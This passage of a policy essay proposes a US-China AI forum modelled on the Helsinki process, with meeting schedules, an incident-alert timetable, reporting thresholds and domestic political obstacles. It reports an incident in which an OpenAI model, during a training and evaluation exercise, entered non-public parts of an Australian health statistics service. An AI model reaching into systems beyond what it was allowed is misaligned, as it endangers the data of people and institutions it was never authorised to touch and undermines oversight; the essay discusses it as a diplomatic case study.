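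Public review meetings allow candour: Western delegates named prisoners at Madrid, and members of an AI forum could likewise name a government that had hidden an accident. Private technical meetings survive political quarrels better, as the American-Chinese maritime talks did in November 2024. An AI forum could use both kinds, with experts meeting privately every three months and ministers publicly reviewing compliance once a year. The founding text should fix the dates, so that no government has to bargain for the next meeting.

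### First measures

Tsinghua CISS, a research centre in Beijing, would begin with misuse by criminals and other groups outside government, especially in cyber attacks and biology. This is a shrewd place to start because neither government has to admit a fault of its own. Brookings' *Steps toward AI governance* distinguishes measures that make a military crisis involving AI less likely from measures that limit the harm once one has begun. An alert procedure could serve both purposes to some extent.

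A standing forum would have to handle incidents like one in June 2026, when, EconoTimes reports, an OpenAI model entered non-public parts of an Australian health statistics service during an internal training and evaluation exercise. OpenAI found no evidence that the model had reached individual patients' records. Australia is an American ally, but suppose another American model had entered a Chinese hospital group's network instead, and Chinese defenders had seen only an intrusion from the United States. The times in the table are illustrative, and the 48-hour steps come from the Vienna Document.

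| Time | Step |
|---|---|
| Hour 0 | The company discovers the intrusion, stops the model and tells Washington |
| By hour 24 | Washington alerts Beijing, naming the systems affected and the time of entry, and gives a technical contact |
| Within 48 hours of a question | Washington answers Beijing's request for details |
| Within another 48 hours | If the answer is not enough, specialists from both sides meet |
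| By day 30 | Washington sends a written account, and the other members get a version without secrets |

An attacker could use the same form to call its operation an accident, just as an army could announce an attack as an exercise. Beijing would therefore need evidence, such as the commands the model had sent, that it could compare with its own records. It could also watch whether the activity stopped. After repeated "accidents" against military networks, Beijing would soon stop believing the explanation.

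The procedure would fail if governments didn't know what to report. Christopher LaRoche warns in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, as summarised by EconoTimes, that without shared criteria one government could mistake a technical failure for an attack. A threshold set too low would swamp officials with trivial cases, while one set too high would let governments keep incidents to themselves. Governments could begin by reporting only two kinds of incident: a model entering another member's systems without permission, and the theft of a model that could help an attacker do serious damage. They could rehearse both before exchanging any secrets, and start declaring large data centres once the contacts worked.

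### Could a rival use the forum to delay?

Talks can take the place of action. A government might send diplomats to discuss safety while its companies train larger models, or demand that others suspend export controls to keep the talks cordial. Governments could also use meetings to collect intelligence. Former American officials quoted by Chow see this as a reason to hold talks, since Washington would gain insight into China's progress and weaknesses, but Chinese officials would learn about America too.

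A member that wants to stall gains little from talks about voluntary warnings, because nobody has to stop anything while discussing them. The Center for American Progress wants the two governments to discuss the pace of AI development as well, and argues that they need shared self-interest, not trust. If those talks turned to a pause in development, the danger would be greater, because a rival could gain a great deal by drawing them out while the other side waited. Members should therefore keep their own laws, safeguards and export controls in force until an agreement replaces them. This need not prevent talks, since the Soviet Union came to Stockholm in January 1984 even though NATO had deployed its new missiles in late 1983.

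### AI moves faster than diplomats

The Final Act took almost three years from the first preparatory meeting to the signing. In a similar length of time, AI went from failing most questions on a hard examination to answering most of them. A detailed agreement about particular models could therefore be obsolete before anyone signed it.

Some subjects go out of date more slowly, since governments will need to know for years whom to call, how many chips a site holds and who owns it. For figures that do change, such as the size of a training run that requires notice, experts could propose a revision. Ministers could then treat silence as agreement, as the CSCE did, and let the revision take effect unless a member objected within 30 days.

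None of this would help much if a model suddenly became much more capable next month. The two governments took four months to get from the Beijing summit to announcing an alert channel, and two months later they were still vague about its use. In the meantime, whichever officials happened to know each other would have to handle a crisis.

### Opposition at home

An American president who signed an AI agreement with China would, like Ford, suffer the political damage before seeing any benefit. Trump's position has shifted within weeks. On 24 September he said of AI, "I want to leave it exactly where it is," and added that China felt the same (Naharnet's *Trump says China, US both opposed to AI guardrails*, 2026). Roytburg's *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (2026) reported that the two governments had just held their first AI dialogue. A week after Xi's visit, Trump rejected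 calls to work with China on AI safety and instead announced a voluntary accord with six American technology companies (The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety*, 2026). By November he favoured "minimum guardrails", though he also promised not to allow strong regulation.

Chinese leaders do not face a hostile Congress, but their security services and army would dislike foreign inspectors as much as Marshal Akhromeyev did. The Toda Peace Institute's *Toward A 'Reassurance Spiral' in US-China Relations* finds that domestic politics makes reassurance extremely hard for both governments. It recommends that each start with unilateral steps that carry little political risk at home and serve its existing priorities.

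A warning system fits that description better than an inspection system. A president can defend it as protection against foreign accidents and criminals, and it doesn't require any company to reveal its next model. Inspections would need broader support, so members of Congress who distrust China should help review the declarations from the beginning. The US Helsinki Commission is the obvious example to follow.
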